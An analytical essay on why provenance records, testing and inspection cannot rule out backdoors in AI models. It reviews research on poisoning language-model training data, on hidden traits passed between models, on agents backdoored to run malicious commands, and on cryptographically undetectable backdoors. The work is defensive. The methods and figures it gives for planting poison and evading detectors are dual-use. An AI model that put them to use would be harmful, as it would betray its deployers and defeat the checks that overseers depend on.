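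Weights can still provide circumstantial evidence of intent. If a string of 16 random characters made a model send files to a particular server, it would be very hard to believe that this was an accident. A rise of eight percentage points in insecure code is much easier to explain without a saboteur, particularly since context-dependent misbehavior can appear as a side effect of training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes this in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and in DeepSeek-V3.1 after training on a mixture of insecure code and harmless conversations. The models appeared well behaved in standard tests but gave more harmful answers when their instructions were about coding, and the rate of harmful answers rose with the share of insecure code. The researchers supplied the insecure code, but they did not need to train the models to treat coding instructions as a trigger.

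Looking inside a model can at least reveal an association. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a feature in DeepSeek-R1 and another in Qwen3 that the researchers link to agreement with the Chinese government. They tested how the features affected answers to 30 neutrally worded questions about topics such as Tiananmen Square. Such a feature could come from deliberate political training or from text that censorship had shaped. Even proof that DeepSeek intended the political answers would not show that it intended the insecure code.

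Evidence of intent has to come mainly from outside the weights, for example from internal messages or from training data that somebody clearly wrote for the purpose. Provenance records could help investigators establish intent because they document how the model was made. But an agency that wants to use the code also has to worry about unintended flaws, which are just as exploitable. After CrowdStrike's publication, any attacker can know which phrases to look for.

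### What passing tests can establish

An official might set history aside and test the behavior claim directly, by running the model on many inputs and counting failures. Suppose the model fails on a share p of the inputs it will meet, and a tester draws n of them at random. The chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

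n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If the army tests the classifier on 10,000 photographs and sees no failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. The patch appears in one photograph in 100,000, which is 30 times rarer. A million tests without a failure lower the bound to 3 in a million, which rules out a working patch that appears in one photograph in 100,000, but not one that appears in one in a million.

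This gives useful assurance about ordinary errors, as long as the test photographs resemble those the classifier will process in service. It also works for natural trojans whose triggers occur by chance, such as soccer fields on bases. A planted trigger can be far rarer. If it requires a particular pattern of 64 bits, random inputs contain it about once in 2⁶⁴ (18 billion billion) tries. At a billion tests a second, finding it would take almost 600 years on average.

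The more basic problem is that an attacker chooses inputs deliberately. The bound applies to the mix of inputs that the tester sampled, in which the trigger is rare or missing. An attacker who knows the trigger can put it in every photograph. The failure rate on those photographs is the attack success rate, which may be close to 100% even when the bound is correct.

Weak effects such as the one reported in DeepSeek-R1 are hard to detect for a different reason. The model writes some insecure code even without a trigger, so a tester has to compare rates of insecure code instead of waiting for a first failure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27.2%, at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 400 responses with the trigger phrase and 400 without it, and must already suspect that phrase. Booz Allen says most companies' acceptance tests run each prompt only once,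 which gives a single sample of what a model with variable output might do.

Testers can do better by searching for inputs that cause failures, as the TrojAI team did with its patches. But a search that finds nothing does not give a bound like 3/n, because its inputs are not a random sample of the attacker's options. Testers have to run the search on models with known backdoors to measure its reliability, and the result holds for the kinds of backdoor they tried.

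## Poisoned documents in correctly recorded training data

Testers can search a finished model only for the kinds of trigger they think of, so an official may prefer to inspect the training data. The second premise of the argument implies that this can also fail, even when the manifest is complete and accurate. How much this matters depends on how much poisoned data an attacker needs and whether someone with both the manifest and the files could find it.

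Most of the recent evidence comes from language models, which can be poisoned at either of two training stages. Developers first pretrain a model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, by having it predict the next token (a word or part of a word). They then fine-tune it on a much smaller set of examples that show how an assistant should answer.

### How many documents an attacker needs

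Earlier studies of pretraining assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. This assumption makes large models look safer than small ones, because 0.1% of a large model's data is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested whether an attack's success depends on that share in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

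The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. They trained each size on about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

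The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The researchers used 300 test prompts to compare the perplexity of each model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is low for predictable text and very high for random tokens. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a success. The increase was above 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

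The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training data for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight model. The largest model needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, though it would have needed about 20 times as many if their share of the training data had decided the outcome. One plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so extra clean text does little to correct what the model has learned about it. Larger models also learn more from each example.

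The researchers also tested a second behavior, switching from English to German. They continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.

It also held in fine-tuning. The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate. In a language-switching test on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to these results, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the number of poisoned examples:

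attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Under this formula, an attack on a dataset 100 times larger needs only about five more poisoned examples to succeed at the same rate. The researchers caution that other formulas could fit their data about as well, so the exact figure means little. But any formula that fits well would have to depend similarly weakly on n.

These experiments tested only simple behaviors, such as producing gibberish, switching languages and complying with harmful requests. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors and, in some fine-tuning runs, almost eliminated them. The main experiments did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic later training, and the largest model was far smaller than today's leading systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) says that the result makes poisoning more plausible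 but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model something as complex as secretly sending out data.

### Later tests with harder behaviors

Work from 2026 supports the finding about clean data better than it supports the number 250. *TARE* (2026), which is mainly about the drawbacks of backdoor defenses, reproduces the effect on a small Pythia model. Attack success reached its maximum at 250 poisoned documents, and adding more did not increase it.

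*SilentCall* (2026) covers 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, a Chinese open model. The backdoor made an AI agent take a hidden action with one of its software tools. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data, but more were needed. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor that worked at least 90% of the time, even when those examples made up almost half of the data. Backdoors that reliable became common at about 1,000 poisoned examples. Without enough clean data, the model misbehaved even when the trigger was absent, which made the backdoor easy to catch.

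Pretraining attacks on agents seem to need many more poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights on poisoned text, then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer's command line. The attacker wanted the agent to run a malicious command when the trigger appeared. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every test prompt and counted a prompt as successful if any attempt contained the command. With 250 poisoned documents, the success rate was zero in all five runs. With 2,500, it was between 0% and 1.4%.

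The attack worked well only with far more poisoned data. When poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the data, or roughly 500,000 documents, the largest model ran the command on 92.7% of prompts for one type of trigger and 10.5% for another. The smallest model's rates with the same share of poisoned data were 13.1% and 2.1%, so larger models were more vulnerable in these tests.

The document counts in the two pretraining studies are not directly comparable. Hu and colleagues' documents averaged about 200 tokens, so 2,500 of them held about as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. The agent backdoor was still much weaker, but Hu and colleagues measured it after a long course of clean training, while Souly and colleagues tested their models straight after pretraining. The later training, rather than the difficulty of the behavior, may therefore explain part of the gap. Nobody yet knows how many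 documents it would take to plant a dangerous backdoor in a frontier model, but the evidence suggests that a developer cannot count on a larger clean dataset to protect the model.

Ordinary quality tests offer little help in detecting such a backdoor. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) corrupted a share of the pretraining data without planting any backdoor. The loss of general quality grew with that share, roughly as a power law. A fixed number of poisoned documents becomes a smaller share as the dataset grows, so the damage that might reveal a backdoor should shrink while the backdoor keeps working. Hu and colleagues' results fit this expectation. Their poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, and their clean model averaged 58.3%.

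### How poisoned text reaches a training set

In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues argued that outsiders could alter public training data at low cost. One of their attacks targets datasets that list web addresses instead of containing the files. An attacker buys a listed address and puts different content there, so developers download something the curators never saw. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites a price of about $60 for poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large image dataset. Integrity controls work well against this attack. If the curators had published a digest for each image, the replacement would not match the original's digest.

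Carlini and colleagues also considered malicious edits to Wikipedia. According to Souly and colleagues, they estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. A digest does not detect a malicious edit that was already on the page when the developer downloaded it.

Wikipedia is a small part of most pretraining data, so Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at comment sections across the web. They tested copies of web pages, so that no live site was affected, and multiplied three measured rates. About 3.4% of pages had comments. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, preserved 71.9% of the comments they planted. Of the pages that got this far, 5.5% passed the quality and language filters from a real training pipeline:

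0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attempt on a random page therefore has about a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents in. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting. Text in online advertisements, however, did not reach the training data, because the software that collects pages does not capture it.

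The filters removed almost 95% of the pages with planted comments, but they also removed almost 93% of pages with their original comments. They rejected pages for ordinary reasons, such as length, language and writing quality, and showed no sign of detecting the poison. Filtering of this kind makes an attack more work, but it doesn't make the surviving data more trustworthy.

### What an audit of the data could find

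Suppose an auditor has the complete training data of Souly and colleagues' largest model, with a manifest that correctly lists every document. If all documents are about as long as the poisoned ones, 260 billion tokens is about 155 million documents, and 250 of them are poisoned. An auditor who reads a random share f of the documents finds at least one poison with probability

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − f)²⁵⁰

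Even a substantial audit of 10,000 documents makes f only 0.0065%, and the chance of finding a poisoned document is about 1.6%. A clean result is therefore weak evidence that there was no attack. If the auditor thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance of such an attack, a clean result would lower that to 0.98%.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one poison, the auditor has to read about 1.2% of the data, or 1.8 million documents. At five minutes each, this would take one person more than 75 years of full-time work. The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognizes every poison they read. The table gives results for auditors who miss some, assuming each poison has the same independent chance of being noticed.

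| Poisons the auditor recognizes | Documents to read for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| All | 1.8 million (1.2% of the data) |
| 1 in 2 | 3.7 million (2.4%) |
| 1 in 10 | 18 million (12%) |
| 1 in 100 | Not achievable: reading all 155 million gives 92% |

An auditor who finds one poisoned document can use it to find the others, since a computer can search all 155 million documents for the same phrase in minutes or hours. This works if the poisoned documents share something searchable, such as a fixed trigger phrase.

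A developer can also scan every document with software. A filter that wrongly discards one clean document in 1,000 would remove 155,000 out of 155 million, which would hardly affect the trained model. The filter can miss some poisoned documents and still work. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 100 poisoned documents were too few, so a filter that caught 60% of the 250 would probably have stopped that attack. Hu and colleagues argue that filters need to catch nearly everything, which is right if poisoned documents are easy to plant. An attacker who expects a filter to catch 90% can plant 2,500 to get 250 through.

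Filtering then works only if the poisoned text has features the filter can recognize. A document that turns from normal prose into random tokens is easy to spot. Many of Hu and colleagues' poisoned documents read like ordinary technical writing, which they say leaves little for a filter to detect. Graf and colleagues saw a similar difference when they had a language model rewrite the text, as some developers do to improve their data. Rewriting removed the poison in gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

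### When the files themselves look harmless

An auditor who reads every document must still be able to recognize a poisoned one. In several experiments, models learned a behavior from training data that did not contain it.

**Indirect poisoning.** *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025) made models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the training data. The training data instead included other texts, generated to change the weights in a similar way to the secret pair. The purpose was benign, since a dataset's publisher could later test a model for the secret to show that its developer had used the data. The models had 135 million to 1.4 billion weights, and poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens.

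The test checked whether the secret tokens were among the model's most likely predictions. A secret token would be in the top 20 predictions by chance about once in 2,500 tries, so even a few matches are strong evidence. For the largest model, the probability of doing as well by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵. Performance on standard benchmarks did not change noticeably.

A search of the data for the secret would find nothing, but quality filtering would catch the poisoned texts that Bouaziz and colleagues tested. Those texts were jumbles of unrelated words, and a standard quality classifier rated all of them as low quality. Bouaziz and colleagues also assumed that whoever planted the texts knew the model's architecture and how it divides text into tokens. They expect that further work could make such texts harder to spot.

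**Traits in unrelated data.** Filtering does much worse against an effect that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered in *Subliminal Learning*. They gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it produce unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. They then removed anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student model on the rest. The student still acquired the trait. It named owls as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, against about 12% before fine-tuning, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*.

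The version that *Nature* published in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports the same for broadly harmful behavior. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that other researchers have since passed on backdoors this way. A reader who inspects the files sees only unobjectionable lists of numbers in the requested format.

The effect usually requires teacher and student to start from the same base model, so an attacker would need access to the model the victim plans to fine-tune. This rules out many targets, but not organizations that build on a popular open model. The researchers also acknowledge that the traits they chose were simple, according to Nature Asia.

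Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) explains it as the student learning a shift in its activations that resembles the one the teacher's instructions produced. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. But in *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues also saw traits pass to a student when they trained all of its weights, although the trait later disappeared in most of those runs. They did not test pretraining, so the clearest risk is to organizations that fine-tune on text from another model.

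An attacker may be able to poison a dataset without writing any of it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that scores existing data by how well it agrees with a teacher and keeps the best matches. Every example in such a dataset can be genuine, with a correctly recorded author and source, because the attacker only chooses which examples to leave out.

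**Backdoors by generalization.** A model can also generalize unexpectedly from true examples. Jan Betley and colleagues showed this in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with outdated names, using 208 names from an 1838 book. The model began to respond to unrelated questions as if it were living in the 19th century. Clarke and colleagues describe another experiment by Betley's group, in which 90 examples were enough to give a model a new persona. When the researchers added 3,000 harmless examples, the persona appeared only when a trigger was present, which made it a backdoor.

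A fact-checker would approve all the bird names. A filter that looked for text in a 19th-century voice would find none, since each answer is only a few words long. Someone reading a small dataset might well notice that the names are old-fashioned, but to reject them, that reader would also have to guess what a model would learn from them.

### Why developers cannot clear a dataset one part at a time

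Large training sets usually combine data from several suppliers. Clarke and colleagues found that training a test model on each supplier's data separately and looking for bad behavior can miss a backdoor completely.

In their main experiment, a teacher instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A Qwen3-8B student trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the same model had written for other users without the German instruction. The student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

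The probable explanation is that the first dataset is ambiguous. Every example contains both the number task and the name, so the student cannot tell which of them goes with German. The additional lists contain the task without the name, which leaves the name as the better clue. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that the student shows when it sees the trigger is

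L = 1 ÷ (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1, and a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values (a = 50, c = 1,500) and q = 1, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone. Adding 100,000 clean ones raises this to 76%, close to the measured result. The formula does not explain every result, since enough poison sometimes worked without any clean data.

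The effect also occurs with data other than lists of numbers. Qwen3-8B, trained on 600 examples of old bird names, showed the 19th-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to Michael. After the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern names, the figure rose to 71.9%, though they found that the model grading the answers was lenient. In another experiment, a patch in the corner of the image caused a small classifier of handwritten digits to misread 9.8% of certain digits as sevens. This rose to 60.5% when the training data included more correctly labeled digits without the patch.

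These were small models, and clean data does not always strengthen poison. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a trait almost stopped transferring when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher. A developer therefore can't assume that clean data will strengthen the poison or weaken it. The same 5,000 files can be harmless in one training set and produce a backdoor in another, so even accurate information about those files alone can't establish whether they are safe to use.

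Removing the trigger from the training data may be a partial remedy. When the researchers removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. They suggest that developers could remove or standardize features that mark the data's source, such as templates, before mixing it. They have not tested this as a defense, and it requires the developer to find the feature that serves as the trigger. Filtering by content is no substitute, because it proved unreliable, in work the researchers cite, against traits passed on through unrelated data.

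### What a manifest proves about a poisoned file

Suppose the manifest for a fine-tuned model includes a file with the 5,000 lists of numbers. The manifest and a signed training record can together prove that the model was trained on exactly this file, and an auditor who opens the file will find lists of numbers, as described. The same would be true if the 5,000 lists came from a teacher without the German instruction.

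The manifest becomes more useful once someone knows that a file is bad, because developers can then search for the file's digest to find every other model whose manifest includes it. Without such records, a developer might not be able to tell which of its models were affected.

Provenance can also give an auditor information that reading the file cannot. If traits pass mainly between models with the same base, an entry naming the model that wrote the lists shows the auditor where to look for a hidden trait, and may be more useful than the lists themselves. But the auditor then has to find out whether that teacher model had a backdoor, which is the question the manifest was supposed to help answer about the student.

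The second premise therefore holds for training data. Better filters can catch poisoned documents that look suspicious, which would stop many of the attacks researchers have demonstrated so far. If the poisoned documents look normal, an official with the complete manifest and every file on it still has to examine the model for a backdoor.

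## Backdoors that inspection provably cannot find

An official who cannot clear the training data can still inspect the finished model, but the argument's third premise is that inspection cannot in general rule out a backdoor. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that no practical detector can work for certain kinds of model. These proofs support the premise better than a list of failed detectors would, because they also cover detectors that nobody has thought of yet.

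### Detection as a game

These proofs need an exact definition of detection, which cryptographers express as a game. A referee tosses a fair coin to decide whether to train a model honestly or plant a backdoor in it. The detector receives the model and must classify it as honest or backdoored. The detector's designer may know exactly how the attack works, but not the attacker's secrets, such as the trigger.

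A detector's hit rate is the share of backdoored models that it flags. Its advantage is the gap between this and its false-positive rate:

advantage = |hit rate − false-positive rate|

A perfect detector has an advantage of 1. Random guessing has an advantage of 0, and so does flagging every model, because that makes both the hit rate and the false-positive rate 100%.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines this idea formally. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, which excludes trying every possible trigger. An advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

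A backdoor is black-box undetectable if detectors that can only send the model inputs and read its outputs cannot find it. It is white-box undetectable if detectors that have every weight cannot find it either. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) states explicitly that these detectors also have the training data. White-box undetectability is the stronger guarantee, since anyone who has the weights can also run the model on any input. If a backdoor is statistically undetectable, even detectors with unlimited computing power cannot find it.

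In each case, "honest" refers to a particular training procedure, and a backdoored model has to look like the models that procedure produces. Several disputes about these results concern whether the honest models in the game resemble the ones people use.

### A backdoor behind a signature check

Goldwasser and colleagues imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key, which it can use to work out how to change a few details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount, so that the classifier approves the loan. It could sell this service to applicants. Unlike the military patch, this backdoor has no fixed trigger to search for, because each application needs its own changes.

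The company can build such a backdoor with digital signatures. It adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats one part of the input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoored classifier outputs the company's choice. Otherwise it outputs the original classifier's result. Only someone with the private key can produce a valid signature, so nobody else can find an application on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree, however they choose their tests.

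The construction works for any classifier, and its proof assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. An agency that rents access to a model without receiving the weights has only black-box access, so its tests cannot rule out this kind of backdoor.

An inspector with the weights has a better chance of finding the backdoor, because Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check. They show that some signature schemes need only a four-layer network for the check, which might look fairly natural inside a larger model, but they do not prove that it would escape notice. An inspector who found the check could reject the model but could not use the backdoor, even after seeing many inputs that had triggered it, because old signatures do not help anyone forge a new one.

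### Honest training with dishonest random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who has the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to training methods that leave some weights at their random starting values. In the method of random Fourier features, a network has one hidden layer, and training sets only the weights after it. For an input x, the output is

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ × cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ)) )

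The algorithm draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random and never changes them. It then uses the data to set the weights wᵢ.

The attacker runs this algorithm faithfully on the prescribed data, but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random and contain a faint repeating pattern along a secret direction. Adding a small secret vector to an input reverses the sign of every cosine, which reverses the answer.

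Detecting the pattern means solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. Anyone with an efficient method for solving it could use a quantum computer to find unusually short steps between the points of a lattice, a regular grid, in hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers believe that this task is infeasible even for quantum computers.

A similar construction for random ReLU networks, which replace the cosine with a rule that sets negative numbers to zero, relies on a different problem, the planted clique. In a large group where each pair of people are friends or strangers at random, someone may have secretly picked a small subset and made all its members friends. If the subset has fewer members than roughly the square root of the group's size, nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether this happened.

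Verifying the provenance of the data and code does not rule out these backdoors. The bank could specify both and demand a mathematical proof that the company used them exactly as told. The classifier could still have a backdoor that no efficient detector can find, unless someone also guaranteed that the random numbers used in training were generated randomly. Publishing the numbers would not reveal tampering, because they would still pass every efficient test of randomness.

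The theorem for random Fourier features also covers versions of the training designed to resist adversarial examples. If an ideal version always produced classifiers that small input changes could not fool, an attacker could produce a backdoored classifier that no efficient detector could distinguish from them. Yet a small change to any input would fool the backdoored classifier. An efficient test that certified the robust classifiers would therefore almost always certify the backdoored ones too.

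The attacker gives up some control over who can use the backdoor in exchange for white-box undetectability. The attacker always activates this backdoor by adding the same vector to the input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract the two to get the vector and use the backdoor themselves.

A more serious objection is that these networks have a single hidden layer whose weights never change. Developers normally train all of a network's weights, which could disturb a pattern in the starting values. Goldwasser and colleagues present their construction as a proof of concept and leave open whether it can survive such training.

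The other concerns how much the backdoor helps an attacker. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) points out that the random Fourier features backdoor can be weaker than attacks that need no key, because anyone can efficiently find input changes that fool the model more effectively. The theorem still holds, so an official could not tell whether the company had tampered with the model. But the tampering would have added little danger, since outsiders could already fool the model. The 2022 paper did not analyze how much the key adds in the ReLU version.

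### Pretrained image classifiers

Most classifiers an army might buy are deep networks, and training has shaped all of their weights. Nobody has a formula for how those weights are distributed. This makes the game hard to set up, because a proof has to compare the backdoored models with a well-defined set of honestly trained ones.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) construct the honest models for the game themselves. They add random noise to some of the weights in the final layers of a clean pretrained classifier, too little to change its answers much. The backdoored models have the same kind of noise plus a weak signal along a secret direction that involves only a few of the layer's many coordinates.

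Telling the two apart amounts to a statistical problem called sparse PCA detection. The detector receives random points from one of two distributions:

N(0, I) or N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

The first cloud of points is equally wide in every direction. The second is wider by a small amount θ along a secret direction v, most of whose coordinates are zero. Researchers have shown that, for suitable parameter values, detecting this stretch is computationally infeasible if solving the planted clique problem is. Under that assumption, no efficient detector can reliably distinguish the backdoored models from the noisy ones, even with access to all the weights.

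The researchers tested the attack on three network designs and three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten categories, the attack's average success rate ranged from 93.5% to 99.6%. On traffic signs, it was lower, at 61% to 75%, and varied widely between runs. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, only slightly better than guessing.

Some individual results were better than that average. One detector, UNICORN, reached an advantage of 0.50 in two of its nine settings. In one of these it flagged five of ten backdoored models and none of the ten clean ones. A detector with no ability would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time, and there were 27 such comparisons, so this may be luck. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the theorem, not the experiment, is the reason to expect better detectors to fail as well.

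However, the theorem fits the tested models imperfectly. The network ResNet-18 classified 94.3% of clean photographs of digits correctly before the attack and 85.2% afterward. Noise alone never lowered any model's accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points. A tester who knew what accuracy to expect could therefore have caught many of the backdoored models with an ordinary accuracy test. The theorem describes what happens as layers become ever wider and gives no figure for a layer of any particular width, so these results do not contradict it, but they do show that its guarantee did not hold for all of the models tested. The vision transformers, a newer design, lost less than 1.5 points, so an accuracy test would be much less useful against them.

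Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, object that the proof compares backdoored models with honest models that do not occur naturally, because developers do not normally add this noise to a finished classifier. Choudhary and colleagues defend this comparison by arguing that whether a model has a backdoor depends on what it does, so a detector that clears the original classifier must also clear a noisy copy that gives the same answers. In their tests, the noisy copies agreed with the originals on 97.2% to almost 100% of inputs.

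This answer rules out a detector that is right about every possible model, but an official does not need one that general. If honest developers never add such noise, the official can reject every model that shows signs of it and will wrongly reject very few honest developers' models. The theorem leaves open whether a detector could recognize the noise itself, so it does not necessarily rule out a useful detector for ordinary pretrained classifiers.

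### Directions that a network already has

Eggen and colleagues use structure that training has already produced instead of the artificial noise. A network that can tell ships from trucks must represent the difference in its internal activations, as a direction from one class to the other. They strengthened such a direction in a trained classifier and then searched for a change to the input that moves a picture along it.

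The experiments covered 16 combinations of network, image set and pair of classes, including medical images of blood cells and skin lesions. On average, the backdoors worked on 85% to 100% of triggered inputs, depending on the combination. Neural Cleanse, a well-known detector, missed all 16. Most models lost little accuracy, though one fell from 93% to 84%.

The same triggers often worked on the clean models. A trigger for making one classifier label cars as trucks succeeded 91% of the time on the clean model and 95% of the time after the weights were changed, but in another case the backdoor raised the success rate from 0% to 89%. The high rates on clean models fit the earlier evidence about natural trojans. A detector that flagged every such weakness would flag many clean models.

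Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their backdoors are undetectable. They reason that an inspector who receives a single model does not know how honest weights are distributed, and that ordinary training also creates strong directions that could be mistaken for planted ones. But unlike the secret directions in the theorems, theirs is not random, and they acknowledge that a capable inspector could estimate it. They also assume that the inspector has no clean version of the model to compare. Their experiments are evidence only about the defenses they tried, and a new detector could refute the conjecture without solving any famous problem.

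### Language models and obfuscation

Two papers from 2024 brought cryptographic backdoors to language models. Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that nobody can tell which of two equivalent programs of the same size it came from. With it, they could plant white-box undetectable backdoors in a class of neural networks and language models.

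An obfuscated network looks nothing like one produced by ordinary training, so obfuscation alone cannot make a backdoored model pass for an honest one. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the honest models in Kalavasis's construction must therefore contain obfuscated programs too. Known obfuscation methods are also far too inefficient for practical use. An official who received an ordinary language model would have little reason to fear this particular construction, and could reject any model that showed signs of obfuscation.

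Andis Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the design behind most language models. Nobody with realistic computing power can find an input that activates the backdoor, even with access to all the weights, so a team could attack the model with hostile prompts for years without seeing the hidden behavior. Eggen and colleagues note that the backdoor falls short of full white-box undetectability, because an inspector might still notice that the model contains something unusual.

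### When unlimited computing power does not help

Given unlimited time, an inspector could solve the lattice and planted clique problems and expose the backdoors that depend on them. Bogdanov and colleagues describe backdoors that even this inspector could not find. Their theorem covers networks of any depth that meet three conditions. The first layer must combine n input numbers into m numbers, where m is much smaller than n, using random weights that training never changes. The later layers must neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as the brightness values of pixels usually are.

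A random first layer of this kind always loses information, so some different inputs produce almost identical outputs. These pairs are called collisions, and finding a close one appears to be infeasible. The attacker first chooses a secret difference between inputs, then draws random weights that fit it. The resulting network closely resembles an honest one, because honest networks contain similar collisions. The main difference is that the attacker knows where one of the collisions is, and the weights don't store that knowledge.

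The maker can then alter any input in a way that barely changes the network's output. In small tests on a single layer, the planted collisions were hundreds of millions of times closer than the best that three search algorithms found. But the theorem does not cover collisions that close. The researchers acknowledge that an inspector with unlimited computing power could detect them, and they only suspect that an inspector with realistic computing power could not.

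This backdoor lets an attacker produce two different inputs that the network treats as nearly the same, whereas the army fears one that forces the classifier to say "civilian". It is more dangerous in a system that compares images, where it could cause false matches or hide a real change. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated it on a network that turns pictures of clothing into lists of numbers for comparison.

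### How much a detector could still catch

The theorem limits every possible detector through a quantity called total variation distance. This is the largest difference in probability that any yes-or-no test can show between honest and backdoored models:

e = max over all tests of |P(test flags a backdoored model) − P(test flags an honest model)|

A detector is such a test, so

hit rate ≤ false-positive rate + e

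Suppose e is 0.05 and the army accepts a false-positive rate of 1%. Then no detector catches more than 6% of the backdoored models. If the army initially put the chance of such a backdoor at 1%, a clean result from the best possible detector would lower it only to about 0.95%.

The same limit applies to certification. A certifier that approves at most 1% of backdoored models can approve at most 6% of honestly trained ones, which is too few for a workable approval process.

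The value 0.05 is only an illustration. Bogdanov and colleagues prove that e is at most about √(m/n), leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, but they do not calculate it for any real network. If those factors were negligible, 0.05 would require the first layer to compress its input 400-fold, for example from a 400-by-400-pixel photograph to 400 numbers. Their clothing network compressed 784 pixels to 256 numbers, which makes √(m/n) 0.57, a limit that would hardly constrain a detector. The formula cannot be improved much, because they also found an efficient test whose advantage is about √(m/n).

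An inspector with several models could do better. Suppose a developer delivers 20 separately trained models, either all honest or all backdoored, and e is 0.05 for each. The limit on the combined evidence is then 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. That limit allows a fairly good detector but does not guarantee that one exists.

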